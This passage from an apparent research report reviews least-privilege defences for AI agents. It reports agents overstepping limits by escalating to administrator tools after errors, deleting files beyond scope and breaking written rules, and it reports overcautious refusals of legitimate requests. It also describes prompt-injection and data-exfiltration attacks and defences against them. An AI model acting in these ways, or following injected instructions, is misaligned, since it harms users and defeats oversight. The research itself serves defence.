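Checking each call separately also misses harm that comes from a sequence of calls. An agent might have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send email, but it should not email the file's contents to a stranger. Reading alone can be harmful, because an assistant that combines a calendar, location records and a contact list may work out a relationship that none of them reveals separately. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the research they reviewed that limits the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires.

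In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against the most dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct an agent with all three to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

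A single tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison cites the official connector for GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories. The connector could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open proposals through which the private data could leak. Outside communication is easy to overlook, because even an image or a link can leak data. Suppliers have usually fixed such faults by blocking the route by which data could leak. But they can't protect a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's web tool, because each tool alone may lack at least one of the three capabilities.

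Willison doesn't trust filters meant to detect malicious instructions. He says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops the idea into a rule for designing agents. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. "Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives three hypothetical designs:

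| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the remaining one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the web; has the user's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up itself |
| Research assistant | Reads the web; sends requests to any site | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Has access to production systems; can change them | Software filters the agent's input according to who wrote it |

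An agent may also switch from one pair to another during a session. It could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the company's internal files. Any planted instruction would still be in its prompt, but the agent could no longer send the files out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harms besides data theft, such as an attacker getting an agent to delete records, which the trifecta leaves out. He also thought it was the best practical advice available, since researchers had just bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks.

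Willison soon objected, posting as simonw in an online discussion, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with those two properties can do damage even if it has no private data. One of the rule's authors replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". This answers the objection in principle, but it requires somebody to classify every system correctly. For example, a developer who mistakenly thinks a shared database is only for testing may conclude that an agent satisfies the rule when it doesn't.

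Deciding what counts as trustworthy input is also hard. Meta suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. The datekit agent reads code and notes by outsiders, works in a private repository and makes changes, so it has all three properties. Filtering out text by strangers would satisfy the rule, but the agent couldn't read the library it was supposed to update, so the developer would have to supervise it instead. Meta accepts that some popular uses will fit the rule badly, including background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

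The rule has another gap because it focuses on a single session. An agent may save notes in one session and read them in the next, so an earlier session can still affect a new one. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were sometimes more vulnerable to instructions planted in their memory than to direct ones, because they treated old entries as established facts. A company that relies on new sessions should therefore treat notes from an untrusted session as untrusted too.

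Meta's rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection. It doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes or with excessive permissions, and Meta doesn't claim that combining two properties is always safe. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose the company adds a second agent that reviews proposals. The coding agent can edit code but can't merge it into the main branch, and the reviewing agent can merge code but can't edit it. Each has a sensible list of tools. But the coding agent writes the description that the reviewing agent reads, so it may be able to persuade the reviewing agent to merge a bad change. Checking the two lists separately wouldn't reveal this risk.

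*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such cases. The paper uses "autonomy" to mean everything an agent could do with its own permissions and those of the agents it can influence, which has little to do with how often a person must approve an action.

Parisel first arranges a company's resources in a tree, with divisions near the top and individual files or services at the bottom. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1), where *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that is higher for sensitive resources. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between a Finance resource and an Engineering resource is 1.75 / 8, or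 about 0.22. Two teams within Finance are only 1.75 / 32, or about 0.05, apart.

One agent can influence another by writing to something the other reads or by communicating with it directly. If they share a resource, the method takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and if they can communicate directly, it compares all their permissions. It records a link if the result reaches a threshold the company has chosen. Following these links shows which permissions an agent could reach through others. The calculation is manageable, since 100 agents with 50 permissions each would require at most about 25 million comparisons.

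Parisel then looks for three dangerous patterns among the linked agents. In the first, an agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it. In the second, an agent seeking access can influence the one that approves it, as in the example of the reviewing agent. In the third, a chain of influence connects two areas that the company wants to keep separate, such as financial controls and live software. A system satisfies "least autonomy" if it has none of these patterns, the company has authorised every link, and no agent's combined permissions span too great a distance.

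In the invented company, one agent supplies evidence to a queue, and another reads that evidence before deciding whether to release something the first agent wants. Each agent's permissions are within the limit, but the method still flags the two agents because their link is exactly at the company's threshold of about 0.22. The link reaches that value because the first agent can write a market-risk report in Finance and the second can read a deployment policy in Engineering.

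A flag means only that somebody should investigate. The method doesn't show that information could travel along the whole path, and it ignores the order of events. It also depends on an accurate map of the company's resources and approval rules. Parisel leaves open how often the flags would be correct in practice.

Using distance to decide which links to record also has a more basic problem. If both agents in the example worked only within Finance, their link would score about 0.05 and fall below the threshold, so the method wouldn't check whether one could manipulate the other. Yet people often seek approval from somebody in their own department. The method could also miss the coding and reviewing agents, because the distance between their permissions is zero if the company's map treats the repository as a single resource. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but give the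 company many more links to review.

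## Is it enough to tell an agent what it may not do?

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not change the tests to hide a failure", is much easier to write than an allowlist, but nothing stops the agent from deleting a test anyway. The instruction can still help where the datekit policy, which blocked a legitimate edit, was too coarse, because a model can usually tell updating a function name from deleting a test.

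A written rule only influences what the model attempts, and several experiments in 2026 measured how well such rules hold up.

### Agents that use more privilege than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tests how agents choose between tools when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, such as healthcare and databases. Each task has three ordinary tools and three high-privilege tools, which might use administrator rights, expose extra data or skip a safety check. Any one of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because using a high-privilege tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones couldn't complete the task.

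In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary tools go through the adviser, the registrar or the course software, while the high-privilege tools include one that writes directly to the database. Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, but the high-privilege tools work the first time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the adviser's tool, got an error with a message to retry, and then forced the enrolment through with an administrator's tool.

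Yang and colleagues counted the tasks in which an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before it had tried every ordinary tool. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Agents were most likely to overreach by using administrator rights or bypassing safety checks, and least likely to do so by changing more records or systems than the user had asked about.

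Errors made agents much more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the benchmark in October for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), and also ran a version without errors on three small models. Qwen3-8B used high-privilege tools in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked and in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration without errors may therefore overreach when a service is unreliable.

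### How much a least-privilege instruction helps

Yang and colleagues also tried an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's request. It told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions, and to retry a failed tool or try others at the same privilege level before moving up. They found that it helped three small Qwen3 models, but less so as errors accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues tested a similar instruction on eight models, with these results:

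| Model | Overreach, Yang and colleagues | Overreach, Parkinson and colleagues | Overreach with the instruction | Any high-privilege use, without / with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% / 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 7.9% | 12.9% / 7.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 9.9% | 77.2% / 53.5% |
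| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 5.0% | 62.9% / 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 3.9% | 87.3% / 69.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 16.0% / 4.8% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 7.9% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 63.4% | 21.3% | 87.7% / 74.4% |

(The published figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM-5 are weighted averages of their results for each type of risk.)

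The instruction looks very effective in the fourth column, but the benchmark doesn't count high-privilege tool use as overreach after an agent has tried every ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have worked. In the last column, which counts every use of a high-privilege tool, the instruction had little effect on several models. They mostly used such tools later instead of avoiding them.

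Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool with its privilege, for example "administer, cost 9/10". On their own, the labels also mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. They worked better when combined with the instruction. Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool when given both, compared with 39.5% with the instruction alone and 18.8% with neither. In a task about publishing an article, the model with neither aid got one error and went straight to a high-privilege tool. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same high-privilege tool. With both aids, it retried the first tool, which worked. Labels that gave a tool's typical response time didn't reduce overreach, so the benefit came from the information about privilege.

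Such results can vary widely between studies. Llama's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The five larger models kept the same order in both studies, so their ranking seems more reliable. Claude had a low rate, but it also completed only 19.9% of the tasks without the instruction, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported failure.

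### Agents under attack

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested how agents use their privileges when under attack. They built GrantBox, a sandbox with 122 real tools for cloud systems, email, files and other services. A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each. It also wrote 50 malicious requests, which gave plausible reasons for actions that would misuse the agent's privileges, such as destroying data or sending it out. They combined each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, for 500 attacks per model in each of two modes.

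ReAct mode is the ordinary agent loop. In Plan-and-Execute mode, the agent writes a complete plan before it starts. The attack success rates were:

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

A plan probably helps because it gives the agent something to compare the attacker's request with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to hijack because they are better at following complex instructions. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek-v3 was the least vulnerable of the four models in ReAct mode but the most vulnerable in the other mode.

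GrantBox tested the models without added defences, so it shows how little protection their own caution provided, but not how much an instruction would have added. A separate allowlist for each task would have blocked any attack that needed a tool the legitimate request didn't need. Nobody has measured how many of the 50 attacks this would have stopped.

### What the results say about newer models

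GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already have successors, and the exact rates from either benchmark may not apply to them. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of GrantBox on newer models. ToolPrivBench makes every ordinary tool fail at first, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in normal work. Comparisons within a study, such as one model's results with and without errors, are more likely to carry over.

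*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each of the ten models tested received a request, a full list of tools and a "skill", which is a written guide to a type of task that states which actions are permitted. The model then had to pick the tools it would use. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests, and on 71.1% to 96.0% of those close to a skill's limits. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice.

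These figures probably overstate the danger. A model was counted as failing if it picked any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one, and some failures were empty or unreadable answers. But the results give little reason to expect newer or larger models to solve the problem by themselves. GPT-5.4, for example, failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Benchmarks of this kind also assume that each task has one least-privileged answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that this is false for about 30% of the tasks in Microsoft's published permission tables. Each of those tasks has several minimal sets of permissions, which allow different operations. An agent shouldn't be marked wrong for choosing one of these sets over another, and a person writing an allowlist faces the same choice.

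### Written and enforced rules compared

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rules such as "each transfer must not exceed $500". Every violation in the tests used a permitted tool, so a list of tool names would have caught none of them. When users made requests that would break a rule, Claude Sonnet 5 complied over 98% of the time if it hadn't been given the rule. With the rule in its prompt, it still broke the rule in 13–15% of cases, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

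Shang and colleagues then trained a separate model to check calls before they ran. It let through violations in about 8% of cases and blocked 6–7% of legitimate requests. The comparison somewhat favours the checking model because it had trained on the same types of rule. Its errors also show that moving a rule outside the agent isn't enough to make enforcement reliable if another model has to interpret the rule. Software can enforce the $500 limit exactly by comparing two numbers, once somebody has written the check.

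Giving a model written rules can even make it break them more often. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two models drafted responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial institution. Adding the same policy to both prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A simple program that checked the finished plans removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, without removing steps that matched what human analysts had done. The models only wrote plans, and a program that deletes every unapproved action is bound to score well on the rules it enforces. Still, it did so regardless of which model wrote the plan.

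Sometimes the model can't apply a rule because it lacks the facts. For example, a company might forbid sending a file to contractors, but the prompt might not show that the recipient is one. In tests of this problem, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding the rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. A check outside the model could look up the recipient in the company's records.

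An agent may also stop following a rule partway through a session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that correctly shared two email addresses and then shared a third that it was supposed to keep private. When the first two questions were about room numbers instead, the same model refused to share the private address.

### The case for instructions and training

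Despite these failures, instructions are worth using. They can cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing the allowlist, and they can convey a purpose, as the rule about hiding test failures does. A paragraph in the prompt also adds little delay or burden on users, and Surapani and colleagues argue that a way of limiting privilege should be judged partly by how much of each it causes.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from telling an agent what the user has authorised. In one task, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder, and an overeager agent also deletes a file with the only copy of some passwords. Across 76 tasks in Claude Code, stating the authorised scope reduced the rate of overeager actions from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 17.1% to zero with GLM-4.6. But in a more varied set of tasks, the difference for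 GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code, which ran with permissive settings, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing. The two products differ in other ways, so stopping to ask may not explain the whole difference.

Instructions should cause fewer false denials than fixed rules because a model can consider the context, but the evidence is mixed. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, the instruction raised the task completion rate of GPT-5.2 from 66.9% to 73.7% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 19.9% to 32.0%, probably because it encouraged the models to retry. It slightly lowered the rate for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 5's refusals in the tests by Shang and colleagues show that a model can also apply a written rule too broadly.

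Training can build in the same habits, but general safety training doesn't seem to do so. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B became far less likely to cause harm, but its rate of overreach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities. The training tasks had the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also reports that a least-privilege instruction helps more after this kind of training.

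### Why they don't replace enforcement

Even a low failure rate is likely to produce failures over many tasks. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 overreached in 1.5% of ToolPrivBench tasks. If that rate applied independently to 100 tasks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 78% (1 − 0.985^100). The rate should be lower in ordinary work, where tools fail less often, but a company may give its agents thousands of tasks a day. An attacker can also search for wording that gets an agent to break an instruction. Claude models have submitted forms against instructions, as a later section describes.

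Enforced rules fail too, when somebody leaves a gap in a list or misjudges what a tool can do. But an attacker's arguments have no effect on a program that compares two numbers. Researchers have tested several enforced defences on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, so their results aren't directly comparable with the ones here.

ToolPrivBench shows where each approach is useful. If none of an agent's tasks needs administrator rights, the developer can remove the tools that use them, and the agent can't misuse those tools however many errors it encounters. If a few tasks need administrator rights, the tools have to stay available in some form, but an instruction and clear labels can make the agent less likely to use them without good reason. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an addition to enforcement for this reason, although they didn't test the two together.

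In the library update, the datekit policy already enforces the package source and the branch, but it is harder to write code that checks whether an edit to a test is honest. The developer could allow edits to tests, tell the agent not to hide failures, and have the harness list every changed test in the proposal, so that a deleted test is visible before anyone merges the change.

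## How much safety do tool restrictions buy, and how much usefulness do they cost?

A tool restriction can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking work that the user wanted. An agent with no tools would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the task completion rate. Researchers have mostly measured both rates on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. Several later systems reportedly stop nearly all of its attacks, and their developers claim little or no loss of usefulness. The claims are plausible, but most of the figures come from old models and the developers' own tests.

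### How AgentDojo measures both rates

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and cloud files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

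In each test case, the attacker's text is in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email or a web page. After the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts. If the money has gone to the attacker, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent told the user. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

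On the benchmark, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly finished 69.0% of ordinary tasks when it was not under attack (the completion rate without an attack). Under attack, it finished the task without doing anything harmful in 50.1% of cases (the completion rate under attack), and the attacker achieved their goal in 47.7% of cases (the attack success rate).

A low attack success rate can simply mean that a model is incompetent. Only about 1% of attacks on Command R+, a model from 2024, succeeded, but the model completed only 25% of ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

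### Restrictions set before the agent reads anything

AgentDojo includes a simple restriction called the tool filter. Before the agent opens any email or file, the model selects the tools it will need for the user's request from the full list, and the harness removes the rest. An agent that is summarising emails therefore loses the tool for sending them, so it can't carry out an injected instruction to forward the inbox. The filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from roughly half to 7.5%. It worked well partly because many of the benchmark's tasks only involve reading, while most of the attacks involve changing or sending something.

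The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example if the user asks it to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests. It also fails when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the test cases. To pay a bill stored in a file, the agent needs a tool that sends money, and an attacker who has tampered with the file can use that tool too. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a weakness that the benchmark didn't test. If a user gives an agent several tasks in one session, an injection can tell the agent to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

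Betser, Bose and colleagues later reran the filter on GPT-4o in *AgenTRIM* (2026). The filter reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 4.6%, but the completion rate without an attack also fell from 71.1% to 62.8%. That drop is a substantial loss for users who may rarely encounter an attack.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, also plans before the agent reads anything, but it fixes the sequence of actions as well as the tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program containing the tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program. An attacker's text can't add a step because the model that writes the program never receives it.

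The attacker might still change a value. For example, if the user asks the agent to send meeting minutes to the address in Bob's latest email, an attacker who can put a different address in that email could make the program send the minutes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

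*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing programs, while Betser and colleagues describe CaMeL's usefulness as very low. However, they took their CaMeL figures from the paper on AgentArmor, a competing system, and CaMeL's own paper has no results for the GPT models they compared. Whatever the average loss, CaMeL will probably struggle with a request to carry out the instructions in an email, because its planning model must not read them.

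MiniScope, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, restricts the agent's credentials. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. Each permission is called a scope, and a broad scope, such as editing a calendar, can include a narrower one, such as reading it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* explains that MiniScope works out which scopes include which others, assigns them weights, and solves an integer program to find the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers what the task needs. If reading a calendar has a weight of 1 and editing it a weight of 3, an agent that only has to check whether Friday is free gets the reading scope.

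The online service enforces the scope, so the limit holds even if the harness has a fault. But scopes are usually too coarse to let an agent send email while stopping it from emailing an attacker. MiniScope also doesn't discuss the possibility that several combinations of scopes tie for the lowest score, in which case the program has no safety reason to prefer one over another.

### Restrictions that change during a task

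Several systems try to avoid the tool filter's main problem by revising the agent's permissions as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules much like those in the datekit policy, but a language model writes them. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that the agent can send messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the policy doesn't permit sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

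The attacker might instead try to fool the model that writes the policy. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. Such a change is called an expansion and needs approval, while Progent applies all other changes automatically. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo test were expansions, so a person would have had few decisions to make.

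With Progent, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. They measured the 1.0% with every expansion of the agent's permissions approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The result shows that the model wrote good policies and was hard to fool, but it doesn't test the guarantee that permissions can't expand without approval. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, though Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer understood security well and would never, for example, let the agent send money without restricting the recipients.

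*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because a malicious tool result might cause an update that loosens a policy. Progent's approval step addresses the second problem only if the person asked to approve the looser policy recognises the attack. Progent also does not stop attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

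Betser and colleagues' AgenTRIM does not require a policy written for each task. It first lists the agent's tools, using the program's code and test runs, and labels each one low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it changes something. While the agent works, all low-risk tools normally remain available. When the agent requests a high-risk tool, AgenTRIM withholds every other tool for that step, and a separate model decides whether to approve the call. This model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's own reasoning, which an injection may have corrupted. However, the summary draws on tool results, so an attacker might be able to influence it.

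AgenTRIM, which restricts an agent's tools, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 24.3% to 2.3%, while the completion rate rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. Completion probably rose because AgenTRIM also gives the agent summaries that keep it from repeating steps. When Betser and colleagues removed the summaries, completion fell considerably. In the same tests, a defence that only repeats the user's request after each tool call raised completion to 78.5% without removing any tools. A fair test of how the restriction affects usefulness would compare AgenTRIM with an unrestricted agent that gets the same summaries.

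Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM tried to make the agent visit a particular website. AgenTRIM treats opening a page as low-risk because it counts as reading. This attack worked about half the time. Willison's examples show that opening a page can leak data through the address the agent requests, so the low-risk label seems a poor choice. Betser and colleagues point out that an organisation can relabel any tool, but when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent became much less useful.

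Iyer and Babu give each tool a more detailed description. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, a tool's description lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it requires. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. At each step, the software looks for the chain of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

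A low-risk tool adds nothing to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The score is the number of steps plus the total risk multiplied by λ, which the operator sets according to how much inconvenience is acceptable. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses eight low-risk steps, which score 8, over that one step. It then shows the agent only the authorized tools that come next in the chain. If there are none, it offers a tool that can obtain the authorization, and if no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

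Iyer and Babu tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their own benchmark. They compared their method with causal filtering, which also shows only the tools the next step needs but ignores risk. Under attack, the models called a dangerous tool in 25% of trials with causal filtering and never with Iyer and Babu's method. The models completed every task that required an authorised dangerous action with both methods.

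These results mainly confirm that an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds. Of the 80 tasks, 20 contained a dangerous shortcut that causal filtering reveals too early, which accounts for the 25%. All seven models had the same rate, probably because the test made most of them choose a tool from a very short list. The method also depends on where authorization comes from. When Iyer and Babu let the attacker forge it, the rate went back up to 25%. Some of the benchmark's legitimate authorizations are weak too. For example, the tool that reads an email can also supply the approval to delete it.

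### The figures together

| System | Model tested | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, rerun in 2026 | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% | Yes, with AgenTRIM |
| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% | Yes, with the tool filter |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79% → about the same | No: different baseline, and some attacks left out |
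| CaMeL | – | Nearly all attacks stopped | Loss disputed | No: no exact figures |
| MiniScope | – | – | – | No: no exact figures |
| Risk-aware causal gating | Seven models | 25% → 0% | 100% → 100% | No: different benchmark, and "without" means causal filtering |

(Completion rates are for tasks without an attack, except in the last row, which covers only tasks that needed an authorised dangerous action. Betser and colleagues supply the 79% for Progent.)

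The systems can't be reliably ranked by their attack success rates, because the baselines vary too much. Betser and colleagues collected the results that different papers report for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defence. The attack success rate was 17% in the paper on AgentArmor, 24% in their own tests for AgenTRIM, 39.9% in the paper on Progent, and 51% in a paper on MELON, another defence. Differences between versions of GPT-4o can't explain all of this variation, because the tests of Progent and AgenTRIM used the same dated version. In testing Progent, Shi and colleagues also left out two of the attacker's goals as unrealistic and corrected the scoring of a third, which may account for some of the difference.

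The comparison between AgenTRIM and the tool filter is more reliable because Betser and colleagues ran both the same way, five times each. AgenTRIM did better on both measures overall. But in the Slack setting, 12.7% of attacks got past AgenTRIM, compared with 4.0% for the filter, largely because AgenTRIM lets the agent visit any website. A company whose agents mainly read web pages might be better off with the simpler filter, if it can accept the lower completion rate.

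### Newer models and independent tests

GPT-4o is now a very old model, and some later models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better without any added defence. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, succeeded 6.8% of the time, which Shi and colleagues reduced to 0.5% with Progent. That is a large proportional reduction, but the restriction stopped only about 6 more attacks in every 100, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. Newer models are still not safe in general, as GPT-5's poor results in GrantBox show.

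No independent test seems to cover all these systems on current models. Betser and colleagues hoped to rerun four competing defences but could rerun only MELON, which did slightly worse than in its own paper. CaMeL didn't support GPT-4o, Progent lacked sufficient documentation, and AgentArmor's code was unavailable. Even the MELON test was not fully independent, because MELON competes with their own system.

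Other researchers are using the AgentDojo benchmark to study models and attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six providers to test whether their relative security stays the same when the attack arrives by a different route. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies software-generated attacks. AgentDojo now has over 900 pairs of tasks and attacks.

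Developers also continue to propose new restrictions and evaluate them themselves. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, the written guides agents follow for a type of task. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (nearly 10%) led agents to take actions outside the user's task. Its restrictions reduced such actions by 88.56% and reportedly preserved legitimate work.

### What the benchmarks leave out

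The most serious omission is attackers who adapt. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four phrasings of an attack on GPT-4o, success rates ranged from 3.7% to 57.7%. The most successful phrasing claimed to be an important message from the user. None of the other three exceeded 6%, so somebody who had tested only those would have concluded that GPT-4o hardly needed a defence. A real attacker can study the restriction as well as the model.

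Shi and colleagues tested three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including an instruction for the policy-writing model to allow every tool. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but people who design a defence may not think of the attacks that would break it.

The benchmarks also contain few tasks that a policy writer would not anticipate. According to Shi and colleagues, the goals in many of AgentDojo's requests are clear enough that a policy written at the start and never updated protects the agent well. Requests at work are often vaguer, and users change their minds, as the developer did who decided halfway through the update to replace datekit. I therefore expect restrictions to reduce usefulness more in practice than in these tests.

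Average success rates can fail to reflect false denials. If a restriction blocks a legitimate call and the agent finds another way to finish, the task counts as a success and nobody records the denial. A restriction can also do most of its damage on one type of task. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, their agent still completed 89% of all tasks but failed half of those that required a dangerous action. A user who relied on it for those tasks would probably have turned the restriction off. Iyer and Babu rightly report the two rates separately. Surapani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege.

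AgenTRIM increased the average time per task from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds and roughly doubled the cost, because it makes extra calls to a language model. Betser and colleagues estimate that CaMeL and AgentArmor take three to nine times as long as an agent with no defence. A four-second delay hardly matters for a library update running in the background, but it would be annoying in a conversation. Restrictions can also save money, because every tool description takes up space in the prompt. In Iyer and Babu's simulation, showing an agent all 100 tools at every step used about 22 times as many tokens as showing only the permitted ones.

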